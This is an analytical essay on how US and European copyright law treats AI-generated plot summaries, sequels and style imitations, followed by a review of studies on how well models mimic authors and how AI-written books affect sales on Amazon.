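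For the second, Stein asked what a "more discerning observer" would conclude after ignoring whatever nobody can own, including stock characters, standard scenes and abstract ideas, and comparing only what is left. An honest lord who is ruined at a corrupt court is a stock figure, but Ned Stark, with his particular family, office and enemies, is Martin's. ChatGPT's summary of *A Game of Thrones* retold Ned's appointment as the king's chief minister, the fall of his son Bran, who had caught the queen with her brother, and the hatching of Daenerys's dragons.

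Stein thought a jury could find this summary substantially similar to the novel. In a passage quoted in IPWatchdog's *OpenAI Loses Bid to Dismiss Multi-District Class Action Over ChatGPT Outputs* (2025), he wrote that the summary conveys the book's "overall tone and feel" by "parroting the plot, characters, and themes". His point about plot is stronger than his point about tone, since a few hundred words can't convey much of the tone of a long novel.

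Judge Stein didn't say how short or vague a summary must be to be safe. Most of the authors' other examples were "significantly less detailed", according to an extract in Chat GPT Is Eating the World's *Judge Stein issues opinion denying OpenAI's motion to dismiss claim* (2025), and he didn't assess them. A developer can conclude that detailed plot summaries carry some legal risk, but can't tell where that risk begins.

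Stein's court has to follow *Twin Peaks v. Publications International* (1993), the appeals ruling that Posner later discussed. The publisher's guide to the show retold the plots and reproduced lines of dialogue. The appeals court held that the guide infringed copyright and rejected the fair use defence. The court thought that someone who had missed an episode might read the guide instead of renting the tape, and that the guide could take sales from authorised books about the show.

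Calling a summary a study guide doesn't make it lawful. In 2017, in a case that Stein cited, another New York judge ruled against KinderGuides, a series that retold novels such as *The Old Man and the Sea* and *On the Road* as illustrated children's books. The publishers had added a few pages of analysis and quiz questions, but the judge found that this wasn't enough for fair use. An assistant that retells a whole novel and adds three discussion questions would be in a similar position, at least if it offered the result to the public.

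In its September 2026 request for judgment, OpenAI (2026) argued that ChatGPT's summaries don't compete with the novels, even if some of them infringe. It said the authors had identified only short accounts of plot and character, much like those on Wikipedia, and that nobody who wanted to read Jonathan Franzen's 576-page *The Corrections* would settle for one. That seems right about short summaries, but the argument is weaker for a summary that goes through a novel chapter by chapter, which is closer to what the *Twin Peaks* publisher sold.

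### Summaries of news and other non-fiction

Stein had reached the opposite result about news six months earlier, in the *New York Times* litigation. According to Loeb & Loeb's *In Re OpenAI Inc., Copyright Infringement Litigation*, the article summaries in that case repeated facts, which nobody owns, and differed from the originals in style, tone, length and sentence structure. A summary of a novel's plot, by contrast, repeats events the novelist invented.

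Reporting facts doesn't protect every news summary from a copyright claim, though. On 13 November 2025 Judge Colleen McMahon, who sits in the same court as Stein, let news and magazine publishers pursue the AI company Cohere over what they called "substitutive summaries". Cohere's model, Command, can look up current articles and write answers from them. According to Chat GPT Is Eating the World's *Reflections on Judge McMahon's denial of partial motion to dismiss* (2025), Cohere replied that many of the summaries put "abstracted facts into new and original sentences" and that any copying of protected material was minimal. McMahon wouldn't dismiss the claim on that basis, and Miller Johnson's *Déjà Sue* (2025) describes this as a factual issue still to be resolved.

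The two rulings are compatible. A summary that tracks an article closely may take some of its wording, order and selection of what to include, as well as its facts. The same reasoning should apply when a user asks for a summary of every chapter of a new history book. An assistant can report all the historian's findings in its own words, but the legal risk grows if it keeps her sequence, best phrases and choice of anecdotes.

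For summaries, the law gives almost the opposite answer to a sales test. A plot summary seldom replaces a novel, yet Stein thought one could infringe. A summary of a history book's findings may well replace the book, but an assistant can lawfully provide all of those findings. Organizing a summary around the reader's questions instead of the author's chapters would make it legally safer and perhaps an even better substitute for the book.

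### Sequels

One output Stein examined was ChatGPT's outline for a novel called "A Dance with Shadows". eWeek's *George R.R. Martin Sues Microsoft and OpenAI for Infringement* reports that the prompt asked for a detailed outline of a sequel to *A Clash of Kings*, the second volume of Martin's series, that takes the story "in a different direction". Martin had published his own third volume in 2000, so the outline was for an alternative to an existing book.

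ChatGPT changed the direction of the story but kept Tyrion, Sansa, Daenerys, Jon Snow and their world. Stein held that a jury could find the outline substantially similar to Martin's work because of its setting, plot and characters, even though it was only an outline and included new events. An assistant that declines to write *The Winds of Winter* but plans it scene by scene might therefore still infringe. A general conversation about which plot lines remain open carries much less risk.

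*Salinger v. Colting* is the best-known American case about an unauthorised literary sequel. In 2009 Fredrik Colting, the Swedish writer later behind KinderGuides, published a novel in which Holden Caulfield, the teenage narrator of J. D. Salinger's *The Catcher in the Rye*, escapes from a nursing home at 76. Although Salinger had written no sequel and wanted none, a New York judge stopped the book's publication in the United States. She found that it took too much of Holden and of the original story. She also rejected Colting's claim that it was a parody or a criticism of Salinger, partly because he and his publisher had earlier presented it as a sequel.

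Although Salinger had no sales of a sequel to lose, the judge reasoned that he might change his mind, and that the right to refuse a sequel could itself encourage authors to write. In 2010 an appeals court set aside her order because she had assumed, without requiring proof, that Salinger would suffer irreparable harm, but it agreed that he would probably win. The parties then settled. Martin's position is stronger because he still promises to write the next volume himself.

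The Eleventh Circuit, a federal appeals court in Atlanta, had been more favourable to a writer who reused another writer's characters. Alice Randall's novel *The Wind Done Gone* retells Margaret Mitchell's *Gone with the Wind* from the viewpoint of Scarlett O'Hara's enslaved half-sister. In *Suntrust v. Houghton Mifflin* (2001), the judges accepted that Randall had taken a great deal from Mitchell, including characters and famous scenes. They lifted a ban on publication because she had used that material to attack Mitchell's picture of slavery, which made fair use likely. One judge cited evidence that Mitchell's estate wanted its authorised sequels to avoid interracial relationships and homosexuality. An estate with those requirements would never license a book like Randall's, so her readers couldn't have got it from the estate.

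These cases suggest a distinction that an assistant can often apply, between continuing a story and commenting on it. Someone who asks how Martin's war ends wants more of the same story, as Colting's readers did. Someone who asks for the war as seen by a farmer whose village the heroes burned, in order to question how the series treats ordinary people, has a claim closer to Randall's. Whether the text comments on the original matters more than what the user calls it, so an ordinary sixth volume labelled "parody" still wouldn't be a comment on the first five.

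The courts were ruling on finished novels written for sale. They have said much less about private sequels written for one reader, because copyright owners rarely find out about them and have little to gain by suing. A user could argue that private, unpaid reading favours fair use. That argument would be harder for an assistant's developer to make, because the developer earns money from the service and the assistant may write the same kind of sequel for thousands of people.

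### What the 2025 ruling left open

Stein expressly took no view on whether the summary and the outline were fair use when he allowed the authors' claim. He still has not ruled on that question and may not do so in his next decision.

In September 2026 both sides asked the judge for summary judgment, a ruling without a trial, based on facts that neither side seriously disputes. Authors Guild's *Class Plaintiffs' Memorandum of Law* (2026) asks him to find that OpenAI infringed by downloading books from pirate sites, by training on them and through the distribution of copies. It doesn't ask him to rule on individual outputs. OpenAI wants him to rule that the training was fair use. In a footnote, OpenAI says that any claim about a particular output would need its own analysis and that the court can leave it aside for now.

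Either side could therefore win on training without a ruling on whether ChatGPT may outline a sequel. Stein's decision on training could still help answer that question, because the parties disagree about whether the outputs compete with the books. Sag argues in his brief to the court that judges should decide how transformative a model is by looking at its outputs under realistic conditions.

OpenAI's best statistic comes from its expert, who searched 95 million ChatGPT outputs for text from the authors' books and found 14 verbatim or near-verbatim matches, nearly all of 32 words or fewer. This is strong evidence that ordinary users seldom receive copied passages. It doesn't show how often ChatGPT writes paraphrased summaries or new stories about Tyrion, because a search for matching text would hardly ever find them.

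On 24 November, the Authors Guild announced in *Fair Use Goes to the Judge* (2026) that the written arguments were complete and the court would schedule a hearing. Rijo (2026) reports in *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times* that news publishers, who assert rights in 10.8 million works, are waiting for a ruling in the same litigation. If Judge Stein finds that important facts are in dispute, the case will go to trial.

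### Style

US copyright law doesn't protect a style on its own. A federal court explained in 1972 that Picasso, for example, could copyright his portrait of three women but couldn't stop other artists from painting three women in the Cubist style. The same rule applies to Ben Lerner's prose style.

Style can still count against an imitator who has also copied other things. In 1984 Columbia Pictures advertised the film *Moscow on the Hudson* with a poster based on Saul Steinberg's *New Yorker* cover of Manhattan, in which the rest of the world shrinks towards the horizon. A New York judge ruled for Steinberg in 1987, calling style one ingredient of expression but also relying on details the two pictures shared, such as particular buildings. Steinberg would have had a much weaker case if the studio had drawn a different city in his spidery line.

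In prose, the equivalent details are usually characters and plot. Suppose a user asks for a horror story in Stephen King's chatty manner, set in a small town in Maine. Nobody owns any of that. The user then adds a group of bullied children and a monster that takes the shape of whatever they fear. This is recognisably the idea of King's novel *It*, but the idea is probably still free to use. If the monster becomes a clown called Pennywise who speaks to a boy with a paper boat by a storm drain, the assistant is using King's character and plot. Only this last version is likely to infringe, though all three may imitate King's manner equally closely. An assistant that screens for the phrase "in the style of" is therefore using the wrong test for copyright infringement.

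The authors suing OpenAI draw the boundary differently, listing word choice, syntax and turns of phrase, along with characters, among the "protected elements" that its models absorb. OpenAI responds by citing the 2015 ruling on Google's book search, which treated information about a book's syntax and "literary style" as outside copyright. Neither argument quite fits a pastiche, because the authors object to what OpenAI copied during training, and Google was giving researchers facts about books, not writing new ones. The older rule about style remains the better guide to the output.

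Laws other than copyright can protect an imitated performer. In 1988 a federal appeals court let the singer Bette Midler sue Ford over a television advertisement in which a former backing singer copied her voice. Ford had permission to use the song, so copyright did not help Midler, and she relied on California's protection of personal identity. Using a music generator to reproduce a famous singer's voice for an advertisement risks a similar lawsuit. The comparison is much weaker for a novelist's prose rhythm, which is less recognisable than a famous voice.

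### Pastiche in Europe

In ordinary English, a pastiche is a piece written in somebody else's style. European Union legislation also lists pastiche, alongside caricature and parody, as a defence for people who borrow protected material. The EU's Court of Justice defined the term on 14 April 2026, in a dispute over about two seconds of rhythm that the producer Moses Pelham had taken from a Kraftwerk recording for a rap song.

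Simkins' *Kraftwerk revisited* (2026) sets out two conditions for the pastiche defence. The work must evoke one or more existing works while being noticeably different from them, and it must use their protected elements in a recognisable artistic or creative dialogue with them. The court refused to let pastiche cover every kind of creative borrowing. According to The IPKat's *CJEU delivers pastiche-style judgment on … pastiche* (2026), it also treated pastiche as distinct from parody and caricature, although one of its advisers had suggested in an earlier case that the distinction was unnecessary.

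Despite its name, the pastiche defence matters little for a page that merely sounds like Lerner, because such a page takes no protected elements. It matters more when a work borrows characters. A sketch in which Martin's knights discuss his late manuscript would be in dialogue with the series. A straightforward sixth volume evokes the series and differs from it, but it mainly uses the characters to continue the story, and it isn't clear that this counts as dialogue.

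Britain also has a pastiche defence, but it failed in a 2022 case in London about a dinner show. The show put the characters of the television comedy *Only Fools and Horses* in a restaurant and gave them some new lines. The judge held that copyright protected the leading character, Del Boy, and that the new setting and lines were not enough to make the show a parody or pastiche.

### Who would be liable

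When ChatGPT writes an infringing sequel at a user's request, a court has to decide whether the user or OpenAI made the copy. Direct infringement in the United States doesn't require bad intent, so whoever made the copy can be liable without having known that the text infringed.

US courts haven't settled whether the AI company or the user is the direct infringer. In an April 2025 opinion for the US District Court for the Southern District of New York, Judge Stein allowed news publishers to plead both possibilities. Their main claim was that OpenAI and Microsoft infringed directly. In case the users turned out to be the direct infringers, the publishers also claimed contributory infringement, meaning that the companies had helped. The companies compared their models to the video recorder, whose maker the Supreme Court had refused to hold responsible for what customers taped. Stein distinguished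 the two because an AI company answers each prompt, while the maker of a recorder has no further contact with the buyer after the sale, and because the recorder wasn't built from the programmes that people copied.

He also held that it was enough that the companies had reason to know about users' infringement. In March 2026 the Supreme Court made such claims harder to win in *Cox v. Sony*, a case about an internet provider whose customers pirated music. It held that knowledge isn't enough and that the provider must have intended the infringement, either by encouraging it or by offering a service tailored to it. A general-purpose assistant looks fairly safe under that rule, unlike a website that sells "the ending your favourite author never wrote".

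The Authors Guild brief offers some evidence of OpenAI's intentions. It quotes a 2025 tweet in which Tarun Gogineni, whom OpenAI hired to improve its models' writing, called it his "research mission" to finish Martin's series with GPT models. The tweet is awkward for OpenAI, but it describes what one employee hoped the models would do and doesn't show that the company urged customers to infringe. If OpenAI itself counts as the direct infringer, its intentions don't affect whether it is liable.

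In November 2025 a regional court in Munich held OpenAI, not its users, responsible for song lyrics that ChatGPT had reproduced in response to simple prompts. The case concerned copied words, and a court might decide differently if the user had written a long prompt with their own detailed plot.

Publishers have trouble proving what users do because conversations are private. In the Cohere case, Judge McMahon accepted at the pleading stage that publishers could rely on outputs from their own test prompts because, as she quoted them, "the record of infringement using Command is not visible to third parties". *Cohere loses its partial motion to dismiss* (Chat GPT Is Eating the World, 2025) reproduces the passage.

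Users are easy to find once they publish. Somebody who sells a machine-written *Winds of Winter* is making and distributing copies regardless of what the assistant's developer has done, and US courts can award up to $150,000 per work for wilful infringement. The developer's terms of service won't help the user much. According to Stein's *Opinion & Order* (2025), the publisher Ziff Davis alleges that OpenAI's terms purport to transfer ownership of outputs to users. But OpenAI can transfer only the rights it has, and it has none in characters such as Tyrion.

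### What the law leaves to the developer

The law differs by country. Colting's settlement keeps his novel out of the United States and Canada until Salinger's copyright expires but leaves him free to sell it elsewhere. Most European countries have specific exceptions instead of a general fair use defence, and many give authors stronger moral rights. A company could write separate rules for each country, but a user in Ohio can post a story that people read in Munich. A single cautious rule for everyone would deny Americans some of the freedom fair use gives them.

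Courts also decide late. The Authors Guild sued in September 2023, and more than three years later there is still no final ruling on the summary or the outline. That case covers models from GPT-3 to GPT-4o mini, none newer than 2024, and in the Ziff Davis case Stein has put claims about later models, including GPT-5, on hold. Any ruling would also concern a finished text, with evidence from both sides about its market, while an assistant has to decide before it starts writing.

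Even a clear ruling would settle only which uses an owner can stop, and owners often don't want to stop them. OpenAI's lawyers point out that Martin's website links to sites with chapter-by-chapter summaries of some of his books. The links don't make the summaries lawful, but they are a reason to doubt that an assistant protects Martin by refusing to write one. Conversely, a historian may object strongly to a full account of her findings that appears the week her book comes out, but she probably has no claim if the assistant has used its own words and its own order.

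## How well models can stand in for a particular author

Readers can get a historian's findings in anyone's words, but a reader who loves Ben Lerner's novels wants his sentences or something close to them. A pastiche can therefore replace his work only if that reader accepts it. Since 2025, several groups of researchers have measured how close models get to an author's writing. Their results differ a great deal, partly because some groups only prompted a model and others trained it further.

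Most people rely on prompting. A user names Lerner, or pastes in some of his pages, and asks for a page in his style. The prompt affects only that conversation. Fine-tuning on Lerner's books changes the model itself, so that it favours his kinds of words and sentences by default.

### Trained writers against models

Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon (2025), in *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books*, tested both methods against human imitators. They paid 28 writers from leading American creative-writing programmes $75 for each passage of up to 450 words imitating one of 50 celebrated authors, including Lerner, Margaret Atwood and Stephen King. The writers worked from 20 sample excerpts, a description of the author's style and a detailed account of what the passage should contain. OpenAI's GPT-4o, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro got the same instructions.

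For the second half of the experiment, the researchers bought the complete works of 30 living authors as ebooks and fine-tuned a separate copy of GPT-4o on each author's work. They cut the books into short passages, had GPT-4o describe what happens in each one, and trained the model to turn the description back into the author's text. They left the passages they based the test on out of the training data so the model couldn't learn the answers.

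Readers then compared a human imitation with a machine one, without knowing which was which. They chose the better-written passage. In a separate task, they also saw the author's real text and chose the passage closer to the author's style. The 28 writers acted as expert readers but never judged their own work. The general readers were another 516 college-educated people recruited online.

The results are odds ratios. If readers pick the AI passage 74 times in 100, its odds are 74 to 26 and the human passage's are 26 to 74. Dividing the first by the second gives an odds ratio of about 8. A ratio of 1 means no preference, and a ratio below 1 means readers preferred the human passage. Because a ratio of 8 means readers chose the AI passage about three times as often as the human one, not eight, the table also gives the approximate percentage of choices that went to the AI.

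| Readers and question | Prompted models | Fine-tuned models |
|---|---|---|
| Expert readers, closeness to the author's style | 0.16 (29%) | 8.16 (74%) |
| Expert readers, quality of writing | 0.13 (27%) | 1.87 (58%) |
| General readers, closeness to the author's style | 1.06 (51%) | 16.65 (80%) |
| General readers, quality of writing | 1.82 (57%) | 5.42 (70%) |

Expert readers clearly preferred the human passages to those from models given only a prompt, but they preferred the models' passages after fine-tuning. General readers saw no difference in style between the humans and the prompted models, yet slightly preferred the models' writing. That preference is for smooth prose in general, so it doesn't make a passage a better substitute for Atwood, though it matters more for market dilution. General readers also agreed with one another only slightly more than chance, so their average preference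 combines very different tastes.

Fine-tuning seems to have worked partly by removing habits that expert readers disliked, such as clichés. Pangram, a program that detects AI text, flagged 97% of the prompted passages but only 3% of the fine-tuned ones. Fine-tuning and generating 100,000 words of raw output cost a median of $81 per author, while the human writers would have charged about $25,000 for a manuscript of that length. The $81 doesn't include steering and editing the output into a book, so the real saving would be smaller.

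Readers in the experiment compared a fine-tuned model's imitation of Atwood with a human writer's imitation, never with Atwood's own work. In a follow-up, *Can Good Writing Be Generative?*, Chakrabarty and Dhillon (2026) explain that they didn't use the author's published text because readers might have recognised it or found it online. They also acknowledge that their writers may not be very good mimics. Someone who writes well in her own voice may still imitate Atwood poorly, so a model's win over her imitation is weak evidence that it could match an Atwood novel.

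The instructions also supplied much of the content. For Ottessa Moshfegh, they described a narrator who tapes the television coverage of the September 11 attacks and keeps watching a woman leap from the North Tower. Moshfegh had already invented that scene, so the student and the model only had to put it into words. A user who asks for "a new Moshfegh story" gives far less detail. Each fine-tuned model also produced only one passage, so the result for any single author depends on about a page of machine text.

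### Does a famous name protect an author?

In *Kadrey v. Meta*, Judge Chhabria guessed that AI-generated books would take few sales from well-known authors. Chakrabarty and colleagues think their work suggests otherwise. When judging style, readers chose the fine-tuned model's passage more often than the human one for 29 of the 30 authors, nearly all of whom critics admire for a distinctive voice. The amount of text an author had published made almost no difference to this preference within the range they tested. A distinctive style therefore seems to give an author little protection from someone willing to buy her books and spend $81 on a fine-tuned model.

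But Chhabria's argument was about names as well as style. In the passage that Chakrabarty and Dhillon quote, he described authors who sell to "people looking for books by those particular authors". A blind test hides the name those people are looking for. Someone who pre-orders Atwood's next novel may want it because she wrote it. The experiment is good evidence against relying on style for protection, but it doesn't test whether an author's name offers any.

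Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon acknowledge that they don't know whether the preference would hold if readers knew which passage came from a machine. They add that a low enough price might win over some readers anyway. That is plausible for someone who reads three romances a week and less so for someone waiting for a particular author's next book, but the experiment didn't measure purchases.

These results are more worrying when a seller lies about who wrote the book. Someone selling fake Jane Friedman guides could fine-tune a model on her real books to imitate her voice much more closely, and a detector like Pangram would probably miss the imitation.

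### What the writers said afterwards

The follow-up used the same 28 writers and the same task, so it doesn't independently confirm the first paper. It had 131 general readers and counted the majority verdict on each pair. Experts preferred the human passage for quality in 82.7% of pairs when the models had only a prompt, and preferred the AI passage in 62.2% after fine-tuning. The fairest comparison uses only GPT-4o, because the researchers didn't fine-tune Claude or Gemini. With the experts, GPT-4o won 12% of the time with a prompt and about five times as often after fine-tuning.

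Readers also had to explain their choices. General readers tended to prefer text that flowed and was easy to follow. One of them, judging an imitation of David Foster Wallace, who was famous for very long sentences, asked, "Why are the sentences so unbearably long in Excerpt1?" A general reader can therefore mark a passage down for being a good imitation, and a model that makes an author's style easier may please people who would find the author's own books too difficult to finish. Experts wrote longer explanations and paid more attention to the narrator's point of view and to particular images.

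The researchers then told 21 of the writers which passages AI had written and interviewed each for about an hour. One was "pretty horrified". Another went back to their own work to look for what a machine couldn't mimic. One feared for first-time novelists, who would have to compete with skilled models as well as with each other. A more hopeful writer said that people "like to have a name attached to things", which is close to Chhabria's reasoning.

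Before the interviews, each writer received 15 pairs of passages in which the AI's had won. In ten, a judge had preferred the AI's passage to the writer's own, and in the other five, the writer had chosen the AI's passage over a colleague's. That selection made some distress likely. Still, the reactions support the worry that imitation can damage artists' confidence and standing even when they lose no income. The models had imitated Atwood and Lerner, not the interviewees, so an assistant that refused to copy the interviewees' own styles would not have prevented these reactions.

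### Writers with no famous style

A model's training data probably includes a great deal by and about Stephen King, but very little by a hobbyist who posts stories online. *Catch Me If You Can?* (Wang, Tripto and colleagues, 2025) studied more than 400 everyday writers of news, emails, blogs and forum posts. The researchers gave five samples of a person's writing, and a summary of what the new text should say, to six models, including GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3. They then used a program trained to recognise authorship to assess whether the result and the original appeared to be by the same person.

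The program accepted about 95% or more of the imitated news articles and emails, but only 17% to 21% of the imitated blog posts. The news figure is weak evidence of imitation, because the models scored over 93% on news without seeing any samples. The summary alone was probably enough for the program to accept an article, since journalists tend to keep writing about the same subjects. Raising the number of samples from two to ten hardly helped.

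Newer models did no better in a different test. *How Well Can Large Language Models Impersonate Individual Authors?* (Gupta and Ishihara, 2026) tested six models available in January 2026 on imitating 100 Amazon customers, chosen for having the most consistent writing. Each model was given three of a customer's reviews and prompted, without fine-tuning, to review another kind of product in the same style. An imitation succeeded if a program measured it as close enough to the real reviews to have the same author.

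Google's Gemini 3 Pro succeeded 32.5% of the time, Claude Opus 2.5%, and Grok 4.1 Fast 1.5%. GPT-5.2, GPT-5.2 Pro and DeepSeek 3.2 never succeeded. Detailed advice about the customer's style made little difference for most models. Gupta and Ishihara had to leave out Perplexity because it kept refusing the task.

These results are some comfort to the fan-fiction writer whose reader fed her chapters into ChatGPT, since the continuation probably didn't sound much like her. But the results come from blog posts and product reviews, not fiction, and an authorship program can detect small habits that a reader may miss. A fan who mainly wants to know what happens next also might not care whether the continuation sounds like her.

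### Imitation or copying?

Gemini's lead in the impersonation test came largely from copying. For each type of prompt, Gupta and Ishihara found about 700 sentences in its reviews that exactly matched sentences in the samples, compared with only 58 matches between two sets of reviews by the same customers. The copied sentences included "happy with this purchase I would buy this again". Gemini kept copying even when instructed not to. A high score for imitation can therefore hide verbatim copying, which assistants already have rules against.

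The same problem affects a study of European copyright law, *Probing Stylistic Appropriation using Large Language Models* (Scharrenberg and Sun, 2026). Scharrenberg and Sun built a scoring system that uses GPT-5-nano to compare two texts on features that European courts may treat as original expression. It scores writing style, narrative voice, characters, plot, scenes and the fictional world from 0 to 1, and separately considers exceptions such as parody and pastiche. They applied it to a very small model, Llama 3.2 1B, before and after fine-tuning it on modernised passages from Dutch books published before 1900.

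Before fine-tuning, average scores for style and voice ranged from 0.08 to 0.30, depending on the language and the set of books. Afterwards they ranged from 0.97 to 1.00. Scores for characters, plot, scenes and setting were between 0.04 and 0.27 before fine-tuning and at least 0.95 afterwards. Further training meant to make the model forget some of the books reduced the similarity considerably but left traces of their style.

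Scharrenberg and Sun conclude that fine-tuning led to appropriation that goes beyond memorised text. Their figures don't establish this, because word-for-word overlap also rose, from below 0.1 to almost 1, and a model that recites a passage will also match its style, plot and characters. They also tested the fine-tuned model with questions from its training, but gave the original model more general prompts. The experiment shows that a small model can memorise a few hundred passages, but it doesn't show how much style the model would carry over into a new story.

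Wang, Lau and colleagues (2026), in *EDITORS Know Your Style!*, tried to separate an author's style from their usual subjects. They used 30 literary authors from Project Gutenberg, a library of mostly out-of-copyright books, and tested with several authorship programs whether each imitation matched the right author's style. With a free choice of subject, a prompted GPT-4 scored about 24 for similarity of style. A much smaller model scored about 53 after ordinary fine-tuning and 57 after a version that discouraged it from relying on an author's usual subjects.

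When the researchers specified what the passage should be about, GPT-4 followed the instructions almost perfectly but scored only 11 for style. The researchers' own method scored 55 for style and 68 for following instructions. It also shared much less wording with the author's books than ordinary fine-tuning did, with an overlap score of 27 against 47. This suggests a model can learn a good deal of an author's style with less copying. But the fine-tuned models were worse than GPT-4 at writing what the user had asked for, which would matter to a fan who wanted a particular ending.

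Copying doesn't seem to explain the results of the 2025 reader experiment. Chakrabarty and colleagues checked their fine-tuned models' passages for text repeated from the books and found that they shared little wording with the originals.

### From one page to a whole novel

A novel of 100,000 words is more than 200 times as long as the longest passage in that experiment. A writer does have to sustain voice and quality on every page of a longer work, as the researchers argue in defense of using short passages, but a novel also needs a plot that holds together. Chakrabarty and Dhillon say that nobody can draw conclusions about long texts from their results. The gap between these experiments and a full novel is especially wide for *The Winds of Winter*, because Martin's readers want to know how dozens of unfinished plot lines end, and none of the experiments required a model to finish one.

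AI stories also differ from human ones in ways that improving the prose doesn't fix. *StoryScope* (2026) compared the narrative choices, rather than the wording, in human stories and stories by five AI models. The AI stories resembled one another, and even after editing for style, a program could still tell them from the human ones, scoring 93.9% on a measure that penalises both missed and false identifications. Gupta and colleagues, who studied the fiction that ChatGPT users request, likewise thought that models still struggled to match the experience of reading a novel or a long fan-fiction story.

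The revised version of the 2025 paper cites a *New York Times* quiz as independent support. More than 86,000 readers took it, and 54% preferred the AI passages. But the newspaper had asked the AI to write "its own version using its own voice", according to the blog post *AI or Humans?* (2026), so the quiz didn't test imitation of a particular author. FlowingData's *ai or human writing passages* (2026) adds that the passages were short and isolated, and that longer ones would probably favour human writers for now.

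### The assistant most people use

Most people who want a page in Lerner's style will type a request into an ordinary assistant rather than buy all his books and train a model on them. The evidence that ordinary assistants can imitate an author successfully is much weaker than the evidence for models trained on that author's books. Chakrabarty and colleagues nevertheless suggest that courts might let companies train general models on copyrighted books only if those models refuse non-parodic imitations of individual authors. They concede that users can get around such refusals by rewording the request.

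Their own results better support controlling fine-tuning. OpenAI offered fine-tuning for GPT-4o, and customers have to upload the training text, so a company could check whether the files are one living novelist's collected works and ask for evidence of permission. That check would catch the method that won over expert readers without affecting a student who wants a paragraph in Lerner's style. It wouldn't stop anyone from fine-tuning a downloaded model at home.

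All three models in the 2025 experiment came out in 2024, and their developers have since replaced them several times. The newest models in the impersonation study are about a year old. The prompting results are therefore the most likely to be out of date, and current assistants may imitate a named novelist better than GPT-4o did. The fine-tuning result should hold up better, since a fine-tuned 2024 model already beat trained writers at imitating a page.

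## Whether such outputs take sales from the originals

A model that can write a convincing page in Margaret Atwood's style costs her money only if people buy fewer of her books as a result. Researchers have started to measure such losses, mostly across whole markets such as new fiction on Amazon. The two large studies of Amazon's book market and the experiments on search and book previews do not measure how many sales any one named author has lost to an assistant's answers.

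### AI text in self-published novels

The most direct evidence on sales comes from Chakrabarty, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Generative AI floods and dilutes the market for books*. They followed 14,419 self-published genre novels, mostly romance, fantasy and crime, released on Amazon between January 2023 and March 2026. A major publisher gave them daily sales figures up to June 2026. They sampled the novels at random within each genre, after removing titles that had hardly sold.

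The researchers ran the full text of each novel through the AI detector Pangram, which labels a book passage by passage. A novel's score is the percentage of passages that Pangram didn't label as human-written. Novels that scored above 25% went into a group with "substantial" AI text, and those that scored above zero but no higher than 25% went into a "light" group. None of the books came with a notice telling buyers whether AI had written any of the text.

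| Detected AI text | Share of titles | Share of copies sold | Share of revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 62.9% | 71.7% | 72.5% |
| Light (up to 25%) | 17.1% | 16.2% | 16.2% |
| Substantial (over 25%) | 20.0% | 12.1% | 11.3% |

The 25% threshold is arbitrary, but moving it doesn't change the pattern. With a threshold of 10%, the substantial group has 24.9% of the titles and 15.2% of the revenue. With a threshold of 50%, it has 15.0% and 7.1%.

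In its developer's own tests, Pangram wrongly flagged 0.04% of human text and missed 0.14% of AI text. But it caught only 3% of the passages from fine-tuned models in the 2025 reader experiment, so some novels in the group with no detected AI text may contain such text.

Most of the novels with substantial AI text sold poorly, but a few did very well. The most successful one brought in $643,000 in its first year, before Amazon's commission. These novels' share of copies sold rose from almost zero in early 2023 to about 20% in the second quarter of 2026.

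### Did human-written novels earn less?

Between early 2023 and early 2026, the number of novels in the sample that sold in a given quarter grew 19.2-fold, while quarterly revenue grew 8.9-fold, so revenue per selling title fell by more than half.

Much of that fall may come from the sample, which contains only books released since January 2023. The first quarter therefore covers three months of releases, while the last covers more than three years. Even at a steady rate of publication, the number of released titles would have grown thirteenfold. Older books also tend to sell less than new ones, so average revenue would probably have fallen even without AI.

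A fairer comparison gives every book the same amount of time on sale. Chakrabarty and colleagues added up each novel's pre-orders and first 90 days of sales, then compared novels released in 2023 with those released in 2025. Revenue per selling novel fell in six of eight genres, and in seven of eight among novels with no detected AI text. The second result is more important, because thousands of poorly selling AI novels would lower the market's average even if no other author lost a reader.

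The exception was the group that combines fantasy, supernatural fiction and horror, where revenue per novel rose by 35% among novels with no AI text. AI text had spread to this group later and less than to the others, so the researchers think a general slump is unlikely to explain the losses elsewhere. That inference is reasonable but depends heavily on one group of genres, and readers may have wanted more fantasy in 2025 for other reasons. Revenue per novel also rose in 2024, when AI text was already spreading, and then fell in 2025.

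The researchers also ranked the sampled novels within each genre. Novels with no AI text held about 88% of the top 25 places in the genres where AI novels were rarest and about 63% in those where they were most common. Part of this difference arises because AI novels will usually take more of the top places if they make up more of the list, even if no human author sells fewer copies.

Chakrabarty and colleagues describe all these comparisons as associations. Sellers chose which genres to publish AI novels in, so a genre could have attracted them and lost revenue for separate reasons, such as price cuts or a change in taste. The sales data also don't separate purchases from loans through Kindle Unlimited, Amazon's subscription library, which makes the revenue figures less exact. The study is good evidence that self-published novels earned less per book as AI novels spread, and crowding is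 a plausible cause, but it is much weaker evidence of how much of the fall AI caused.

It also tells us little about what refusals would achieve, because the researchers didn't see the sellers' prompts.

### Rare phrases from older books

The case for declining would be stronger if AI novels sold well because they borrowed from particular authors. Chakrabarty and colleagues looked for borrowing by searching for rare phrases, which are strings of at least five words that appear in no more than five volumes on Google Books and nowhere in a large snapshot of the web. One example is "The question circled his mind like a vulture".

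Among the 200 top-earning novels with substantial AI text, such phrases made up 41.6% of the words on average. The figure was 37.2% for the top 200 with no AI text, and 19.1% for 200 books that had won or been nominated for major literary prizes. So popular self-published novels by people share almost as much rare wording with older books as the AI novels do, and genre conventions may explain much of the overlap.

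The AI novels that earned more also contained more of this wording, with coverage rising by 7.6 percentage points for each tenfold increase in revenue. Human-written bestsellers showed no clear trend, but the difference between the two trends was not quite statistically significant. The method can't show that a novel copied from a specific book, so it can't identify authors who lost sales.

### What readers gained

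Reimers and Waldfogel (2026), in *AI and the Quantity and Quality of Creative Products*, studied how the same wave of books affected readers. Amazon's monthly ebook releases roughly tripled, from about 100,000 in 2020–2022 to more than 300,000 in late 2025. The economists ran Pangram on 1,000-word previews of about 48,000 books and estimated that over half of the books released in 2025 contained AI text. That estimate is much higher than the 20% in the study of novels, partly because they covered every category and included books that almost nobody bought.

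Sales figures were unavailable for most books, so the number of customer ratings was used as a substitute. AI books got about 61% fewer ratings than human-written books from the same category and month. Most of that gap exists because new authors and less successful ones use AI more. Between AI and human-written books by the same author, the gap was only 35% to 40% as large.

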